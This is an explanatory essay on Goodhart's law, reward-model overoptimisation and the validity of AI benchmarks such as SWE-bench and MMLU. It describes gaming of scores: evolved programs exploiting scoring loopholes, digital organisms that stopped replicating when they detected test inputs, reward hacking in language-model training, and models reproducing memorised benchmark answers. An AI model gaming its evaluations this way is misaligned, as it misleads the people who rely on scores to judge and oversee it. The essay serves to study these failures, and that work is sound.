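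Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced a motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high to begin with. Krcah therefore switched to scoring the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better. They consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long pole, and the block Krcah measured was the foot of the pole. They kicked the foot off the ground and fell head first, and it swung high into the air as they turned over.

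GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, scores each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in a set of text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score.

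Charles Ofria's experiment needed the most repairs. He was studying how digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves) cope with harmful mutations, and he wanted to block any mutation that made them replicate faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the ordinary environment. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up replication, so some passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

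We can learn little from these stories about how often such things happen, since Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and chose the best of 90 submissions. The stories are better evidence of how it happens. In each case the formula matched the aim for the candidates the programmer had in mind, but the algorithm also produced others that nobody had considered. Lehman and colleagues add that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, so a search is likely to find the loophole first.

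### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Economists and psychologists had described the same problem in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart was then an adviser at the Bank of England, where he had helped to estimate how much money people wanted to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and Goodhart (1984) recounts in *Problems of Monetary Management* that it became one of the arguments for the new approach to monetary management the UK authorities adopted in 1971. Within a couple of years, the relationship no longer held for the main measure of money.

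Other countries had similar experiences. Central banks tended to target whichever measure of money had the steadiest relationship with incomes. In an account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart found it remarkable that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the chosen measures. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, he remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line". The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

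The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated his law while writing about the evaluation of government programmes. The more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, for example, schools hired contractors to teach disadvantaged children and paid them according to the children's gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators of schooling where teachers aimed at general competence, so in this case the payment had spoiled the measure. He also cited Soviet factories, which made the largest nails when their target was set by weight and the smallest when it was set by number.

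Campbell's law depends on people who have a reason to move the number, so it does not cover Sims's creatures.

### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together.

Noise in a measure is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If a laboratory ranks a hundred versions of a language model on a short test, the top version is probably good, but it was probably also lucky with the questions, because selecting for a high score selects for both ability and luck.

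In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the earlier relationship between the score and what it stands for no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a scoring model trained on answers of moderate length, where longer answers are always better. The model then gives high scores to extremely long answers, though extra length adds nothing beyond some point. Sims's falling creatures are another example, because speed is a fair sign of locomotion only among bodies of ordinary height.

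Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy directly and the goal does not change with it. Suppose informative answers tend to be long because they contain more facts. Someone choosing among existing answers could then reasonably pick a long one. But training a model to write longer answers may only produce padding, because length did not cause the answers to be informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

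In the adversarial form, another party has goals of its own, as the Texarkana contractors did. In AI, that party may be a developer who trains a model for the test that buyers consult, or it may be the AI system itself. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak to manipulate a scoring model deliberately, but today's agents sometimes exploit the way people score them.

The remedies differ. More test questions reduce noise, but they would not have helped Sims, who measured speed perfectly well.

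### The best of a thousand noisy scores

In the regressional case, suppose a candidate's score P is the sum of its ability T and an error E, where T and E are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate that scores p has an expected ability of p/2, because ability and error have the same distribution and so each accounts for half of the score on average.

Now suppose a researcher scores 1,000 candidates and keeps the best. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. Scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is √2 and the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. The winner's expected ability is half that, about 2.3. A researcher who could see ability directly would have chosen a candidate with an average ability of 3.24. Selecting on the noisy score therefore achieves about 71% of the possible improvement,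 and the winning score is on average twice the actual improvement.

When the error has a different variance, the expected ability is

p × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

which Gao and colleagues also derive. The table shows the average winner among 1,000 candidates as the error grows.

| Variance of error | Winner's score | Winner's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
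| 4 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 10.2 | 1.0 |

A test with more random error raises the winner's score but lowers its ability. Adding candidates also widens the gap between score and ability. If ability and error have equal variances, the best of ten candidates scores about 2.2 and has an ability of 1.1, while the best of a million scores about 6.9 and has an ability of 3.4. The same gap arises when a company tests many variants of a model and publishes the top result.

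But the winner's ability rises at every step from ten candidates to a million. Under these assumptions, it is still best to choose the candidate with the highest score, and the only mistake is to treat that score as the candidate's true ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat because Bayes' rule gives the correction, whereas a sharp change of behaviour at the extremes is harder to anticipate. A researcher who does not know the variances can test the winner again on new questions. The new errors are independent of the old ones, so the second score will average 2.3.

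However, the highest scorer is sure to be the best choice only if all the candidates' scores are equally noisy. If candidate A scores 4 on a test with error variance 1, its expected ability is 2. If candidate B scores 3 on a longer test with error variance 0.25, its expected ability is 3/1.25, or 2.4, so B is the better choice.

### When errors have the heavier tail

Normal distributions have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. An ability more than 5 standard deviations above the mean would turn up about once in 3.5 million candidates. Some errors aren't normally distributed. For example, a bug in the scoring code may usually add nothing but occasionally add a million points.

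Suppose ability is still normal, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. An error above 30 then occurs about once in 900 candidates. On average, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has a score of about 56 and an ability of about 0.08, where the population average is 0. The top scorer among a million averages a score of about 1,800 and an ability of about 0.003. The top scorer almost always has a huge error, so a point or two of ability rarely changes which candidate scores highest.

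Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if error is independent of ability and its tail is sufficiently heavier than ability's, then as the required score rises, the expected ability of those who reach it falls back to the population average. They also prove that if the error's tail is light enough and ability has no upper limit, expected ability rises without limit. So two proxies could correlate equally well with ability across ordinary candidates and still give opposite results under strong selection.

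El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. The example shows a little of both. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million lowers the winner's average ability, so the extra selection does harm. But the winner is never worse on average than a candidate chosen at random, because when error is independent of ability, a more able candidate always has a better chance of winning. Selection could make the winner worse on average than a random candidate only if high error went together with low ability.

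Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models. People choose between pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To limit the damage from mistakes in the reward model, developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. They measure this movement by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to the same outputs.

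The KL penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model produces an answer with a reward of one million once in 100 million attempts. If training raises that frequency to once in 10,000, the average reward rises by about 100, yet the KL divergence stays below 0.001 because the model behaves as before nearly all the time. Its answers may be no more useful than they were. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a Rényi penalty, which increases much more when a rare answer becomes common, keeps the reward bounded under stated conditions on the tail. This limits how far the proxy can be inflated, but does not by itself make high-scoring answers good.

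Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's rewards for 16,000 language model answers were close to normally distributed, and a search for text with extreme rewards found only modest rewards. They could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so a heavy tail might still exist. But if the tails are light, something else must explain why training on a reward model can make answers worse.

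### A measured rise and fall

Gao and colleagues had measured that decline two years earlier. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They defined its scores as the true quality of the answers and called them the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised answers against each proxy and recorded how the gold reward changed.

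They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects the early gain, and β determines how quickly the gain wears off. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy's own score keeps rising.

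If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula (both values are invented), the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = α/(2β) = 2. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among 1,000 gives a gold reward of 0.95. Choosing among 60,000 gives 0.66, so the extra 59,850 answers use a great deal of computing and reduce the gold reward by a third.

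Gao and colleagues settled on the form of their formula using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. β fell smoothly as the proxy grew larger. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the training early.

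Gao and colleagues observe that independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce this curve, because under such noise true quality always rises with the score. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which answers drift outside the range the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. They found light tails, so they suspect that error and quality are not independent, and that text which earns an undeserved reward tends to be bad in other ways.

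An example adapted from theirs shows how much independence matters. Suppose a test is exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero. Even so, the highest scores go to middling candidates with lucky errors, and as the threshold rises, the expected ability of those who pass approaches a ceiling of one standard deviation above average. Explaining Gao's curve takes something stronger, because quality there falls instead of levelling off.

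The gold reward was another network of the same family, so the curves leave out any gap between what human judges choose and what people really want, a limit the experiment's designers acknowledge. The models also date from the GPT-3 period.

Later work has found the pattern more widely but has not shown that it is universal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same inverted U in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues never found a clean law for the amount of preference data, the quantity a developer can most easily buy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, direct preference training and best-of-n selection, and concludes that optimisation systematically pushes a model towards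 whatever its evaluator fails to detect.

Selecting for a proxy score seems to pull it away from what it stands for only in some cases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that found four possible outcomes when a system selects among answers: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Which one occurs depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that selection favours, so knowing that a proxy is imperfect is not enough to predict the outcome.

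A score can clearly fail without making anything worse. The same paper reports that an automatic search over prompt wording raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0%. The improvement came from imitating vocabulary, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before, so the score was no longer informative.

### When optimising a proxy does no harm

Some errors do not affect selection. If a test gives every candidate ten points too many, it still ranks them correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses a constant error of this kind to show that inaccuracy alone does not cause over-optimisation. Any other distortion that preserves the candidates' order is also harmless if the score is used only to pick the best one.

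Random errors are also fairly harmless if they are independent of ability and have light tails, as in the table. Heavy tails in ability can even help. If a few candidates are far better than the rest and the errors are modest, an extremely high score is good evidence of extremely high ability. This is one reason to be careful about capping scores, a common remedy. Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap protects against freak errors, but that a stock-trading program trained on capped profits would get no extra reward for very large gains and no extra penalty for very large losses, which matter most to its owner.

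Moderate optimisation is usually safer than extreme optimisation. Quality really does improve over the first part of Gao's curve, so a developer who stops there has used an imperfect proxy successfully. Renewing the proxy also helps. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers divide the same total training into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh judgements before each one, the final gold reward rises by βd log k. This calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, and renewing the proxy does not reduce the part of the gap between proxy and gold reward that comes from noise.

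Fixing the measure can work too. After programmers corrected the scoring or banned certain tricks, GenProg produced working repairs and Sims's creatures evolved real ways of moving. But Krcah's first fix only changed the trick, and Ofria's first fix only slowed it down, so a fixed measure needs checking as much as the original did.

In practice, it is hard to know when to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had the gold reward to compare with; the peak didn't show in the proxy's score. A developer without a gold reward needs independent evidence, such as human judgement of a sample of answers or a new test not used in the selection. Krcah's record jumps looked like progress in the numerical output, and he found out about the poles by watching the creatures move.

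## Do current benchmarks measure the abilities they name?

Krcah found out what his jumping creatures were doing by watching them. A language model's multiple-choice answers reveal much less, so anyone who uses a "reasoning" benchmark relies on its makers' justification for saying it measures reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the justifications given for 445 benchmarks.

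### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to remove off-topic papers, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers cut these to 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what ability the benchmark's makers wanted to measure, what tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they concluded. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are primary-school word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the key.

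About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but 48% of those definitions were contested. If the papers with no definition are included, nearly six in ten benchmarks lacked an agreed definition of what they measured. Finding a route across a two-dimensional map is easy to define, while "harmlessness" means different things to different people. In a later article, *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues connect this to a change in what researchers test. Ten years ago a typical benchmark measured how accurately a program read handwritten digits, whereas a benchmark today may be presented as a test of reasoning. A contested definition does little harm if the benchmark's makers state it, because users can then see whether it fits their purpose.

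Researchers often chose questions for convenience. About 12% of the benchmarks took all their questions from data that happened to be available, and another 27% took some. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that people sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Only 17% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks.

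Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the small leaderboard described earlier, for example, model A labelled 190 of 200 images correctly and model B labelled 184, a lead of three percentage points. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about two points in B's favour to about eight in A's. A ranks first, but 200 images are too few to show that it is better.

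Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability, test only that ability, choose questions that represent the whole task, and explain the drawbacks of any data they reuse. They should also check whether models have already seen the questions, compare models statistically, study models' mistakes, and argue openly for the test's validity. One academic who reviewed the study said much of this is ordinary good scientific practice. Testing one ability alone is difficult, however. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, such as JSON, so a model may score badly on a chemistry test because it formats its answers incorrectly. The proposed remedy is to test the formatting skill separately and take it into account.

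Bean and colleagues apply the recommendations to GSM8K and consider it a generally valid test of primary-school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They consider it less valid as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

The percentages in the review are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some very influential ones. It assesses only what papers report, so a benchmark could still be a good test even if its makers never argued for its validity. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of validity.

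### The museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) had already raised an objection that better documentation cannot answer. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argues that a limited set of tasks cannot measure general ability. The title comes from a 1974 children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to show everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots and a room for things you find on a wall, but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

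Raji and colleagues argue that AI researchers are wrong to treat ImageNet as a measure of visual understanding, or GLUE, a collection of language tasks, as a measure of language understanding. A benchmark consists of particular data that particular people collected for some purpose, so it cannot represent an ability without boundaries. Raji and colleagues accept that these benchmarks are useful but object to calling the results general.

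A finite benchmark could represent a wider range of tasks if its tasks were drawn at random from that range. A poll of 1,000 voters can represent a country of millions because the pollster can draw names at random from a list of voters. There is no usable list of everything that calls for intelligence. Legg and Hutter's set of environments is one in theory, but nobody can test a system on all of them. In practice, benchmark designers have to choose the tasks, and the score describes performance on those tasks.

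A small test of a broad ability may still be useful if it predicts performance on many other tasks, but the evidence for that would cover only tasks that somebody had also tested. Claims about a narrower ability are easier to check. Programming looks like a favourable case, since one can run a program and see whether it works.

### How SWE-bench scores a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. A user who finds a fault describes it in a public report called an issue. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the software.

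For each problem, the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair. It writes a change without seeing the tests that will score it. Some of those tests failed on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already passed and are run again to check that the change has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The tests in SWE-bench mostly come from the original pull request, so they were written to check one particular repair. OpenAI found that many of them would reject other correct repairs, and it hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three assigned to each. In August 2024 it released the 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of how well AI systems program.

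### Correct fixes that fail

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures, so it reviewed the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

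In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of one particular solution. One issue was that a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's structure ignored type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed it created a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, but the issue description doesn't mention the name. A model could therefore fix the tool correctly and still fail the tests because it gave its function a different name.

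In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the problem description did not ask for. One description concerns a function that finds numbers x for which xⁿ leaves a given remainder when divided by p. The function sometimes missed the answer x = 0. For example, x = 0 is correct when x⁵ has to leave the same remainder as 289 on division by 17, because 289 is 17 × 17. The original pull request fixed this fault and two others in the same function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault described but failed the tests for the other two.

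OpenAI chose the 138 problems because they were hard, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score at most 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Much of the slowdown could therefore have come from faults in the test, which make strong models look less able than they are.

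### Answers the models had seen

The second part of OpenAI's audit found a fault that raises scores instead of lowering them. The 12 projects are public, and many companies train their models on public code, which includes the repairs. OpenAI first noticed this when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the audit had found almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new option called `edit_only` that the problem description does not clearly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 wrote that the option was perhaps added "around 4.1 or 4.2", and it did appear in Django 4.1.

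OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, with up to 15 turns for each. All three reproduced the human repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only one problem's ID number, Gemini wrote out the problem's description and the full repair, including line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI checked for such leaks with another model and read the strongest examples by hand.

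These examples show that the models had seen some of the problems. They don't show how much this raised the models' scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. Its conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the examples don't establish it.

The narrow tests increase the effect of contamination on scores. A model that has never seen the diagram tool's repair is unlikely to choose the name `get_annotation`, while one that remembers the repair will use it. So if two models program equally well, the one that remembers the repair better passes and the other fails. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

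### Passing fixes that maintainers would reject

A fix that passes the tests may still not be good enough to use. In March 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. They decided whether they would merge it and, if not, gave the main reason.

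Maintainers do not always judge changes consistently, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

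Some of the changes that maintainers rejected had passed the tests even though they did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These style problems may not matter to someone who treats SWE-bench only as a test of whether code works, but they matter to a company that wants to use the code without further editing. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many more changes passed the tests, but the share that also satisfied the maintainers hardly rose.

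METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally receives comments and revises. Better instructions might have resolved many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human repairs. The study covers one benchmark, and its newest model dates from 2025. The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference was no longer statistically significant when it counted only models that were the best of their time.

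Maintainers, like the psychiatrist with the desk blotter, are a fallible standard of comparison. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs, although the projects had once merged all of them. The adjusted figure is therefore a fairer summary than the raw gap of 35 points.

In one of METR's smaller checks, the maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected change on only one issue. OpenAI's audit found faults in more than half of the problems it examined, but the samples differ. OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up, while METR's models included older ones that failed many sound problems through ordinary mistakes. METR's sample is also too small to give a precise rate, since one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

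### A replacement with similar faults

In its audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer, more realistic, and drawn from private as well as public code. A check had also found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

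An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the whole benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and together judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any faults it missed.

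Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that demand one particular solution and descriptions that leave out something the tests require. Some descriptions pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. These tests inflate scores even when a model is trying to do the job properly, and a model that looks for ways to raise its score without doing the job can exploit them.

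The best score shows that a model can pass some "broken" tasks. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests can account for at most about 69 of these. For the rest, either the model guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the faults were less serious than the engineers thought.

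An invented example shows how the two kinds of fault combine. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Of these, 70 have sound tests, 20 have tests so strict that every solution fails, and 10 have tests so weak that half of all wrong solutions pass. One model can correctly solve 60% of the tasks in each group, and another can solve 80%.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on 70 sound tasks | 42 | 56 |
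| Passes on 20 strict tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Passes on 10 weak tasks | 8 | 9 |
| Benchmark score | 50 | 65 |
| Tasks it can really do | 60 | 80 |

The faults partly cancel out, so neither score is wildly wrong. The stronger model still comes first, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 15. A buyer could still use the scores to pick the better model, but they would mislead anyone trying to estimate how much work it can take over.

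OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models. This avoids the mismatch between an old issue and the tests someone happened to write for it, and keeping the tasks private reduces contamination. Writing such benchmarks is expensive, but audits have become cheaper because models can now do much of the checking.

### Wrong answer keys

Multiple-choice benchmarks can mark correct answers as wrong because of errors in their answer keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 questions from MMLU to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models'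 shared answer was right in 61 of them.

One MMLU question asks what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when somebody imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer in the key is that both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct, because GDP counts what a country produces and the system was made abroad. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reproduces another MMLU question, which asks for a biotic factor, meaning one that involves living things. The answer in the key is the destruction of the ozone layer, although a sudden loss of animal food is among the options.

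Looking for keys that all 12 models disagree with misses many errors. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 keys among the same questions, and the models had unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the originals. Together, the two efforts found 114 wrong keys, about 2% of the questions. These errors hardly matter when models score 60%, but they matter a great deal when the best models are a point or two apart near the top of the scale. A model that matched every key would be giving at least 114 wrong answers, a strong sign that it had memorised the key.

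Agreement among models does not prove that an answer key is wrong, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which covers three models on a test with images, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of questions. Yue and Vance's finding is convincing because people checked the disputed answers. The evidence is weaker in *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, because another language model did the checking. That model classified the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models missed. Removing these and 60 other doubtful questions did not change the models' ranking.

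The scoring program can make mistakes even when the answer key is correct. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives the example of a program that marks "4.00" as wrong because the key says "4". Such faults are easy to fix once noticed, and reading a sample of the answers marked wrong is a quick way to find them.

### A bias test that depends on reasoning

The accuracy score on BBQ, the social bias test with the question about Maria and John at the gym, seems to depend partly on reasoning, and correcting the answer key would not fix this. The study by Desai and colleagues left some doubt about whether the score does depend on reasoning.

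A separate analysis by the research institute Ai2 reduces that doubt. Its statistical method, *BenchMIRT*, uses the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks to estimate which underlying abilities best predict a correct answer to each question. The method is given no information about what the benchmarks are supposed to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety. BBQ was much more closely associated with reasoning than with safety. One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for prejudice about age but also requires a model to keep track of who did what.

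BBQ could still be related to bias despite this result. Many of the other safety tests in the analysis measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a model could be good at refusing and still prejudiced. Bias might be a third dimension that these tests could not reveal because most of them measure other things. But both analyses suggest that a low BBQ accuracy score may partly reflect poor reasoning, and that a rising score may partly reflect better reasoning with no change in prejudice.

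This matters more because, as Desai and colleagues note, companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model. Companies report BBQ's separate bias score less often. As another remedy, a tester could follow the advice to test unwanted skills separately by asking questions with the same structure about people whom no stereotype distinguishes, and see how many of the mistakes remain.

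Extra knowledge may lower a model's score on DecodingTrust-Fair, another test that Desai and colleagues examined. The model has to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender, and it scores badly if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about existing inequality may make more unequal predictions. Whether that should count as bias depends on the definition, and a company that used such predictions to decide on loans might reasonably count it as bias.

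Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that two benchmarks with the same answer format tended to rank models similarly. Format predicted this similarity about twice as strongly as the named ability did. In *Validity*, a chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's 2026 textbook, Truong and Koyejo use the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for score differences that come from something other than the ability being tested. Their example is models that favour option A and so do better when A is correct.

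### Right once and right every time

A benchmark with sound questions and correct answer keys can still fail to measure what a user needs to know. Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right on a single try, but someone who wants a model to process invoices unattended needs to know whether it will be right every time.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the difference between solving a problem once and solving it consistently, using 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model tried them repeatedly. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, and all five solved every group when one success in four was enough. When success had to be consistent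 across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

Two models with the same single-try accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose each is right 97% of the time and gets four tries at each question. If the first always fails the same 3% of questions, it will be right on all four tries for the other 97%. If the second makes its mistakes at random, it will be right on all four tries for only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the questions. A user can learn to avoid the first model's fixed weakness, but the second may fail anywhere. Reporting the four-try result alongside single-try accuracy requires only the extra runs.

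The 85.8% average understates how reliable models are on easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and they preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. A company that processes typed invoices should therefore expect better results than the average, and one that processes photographs of invoices should run its own test.

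## Do scores on different tests reflect one general ability?

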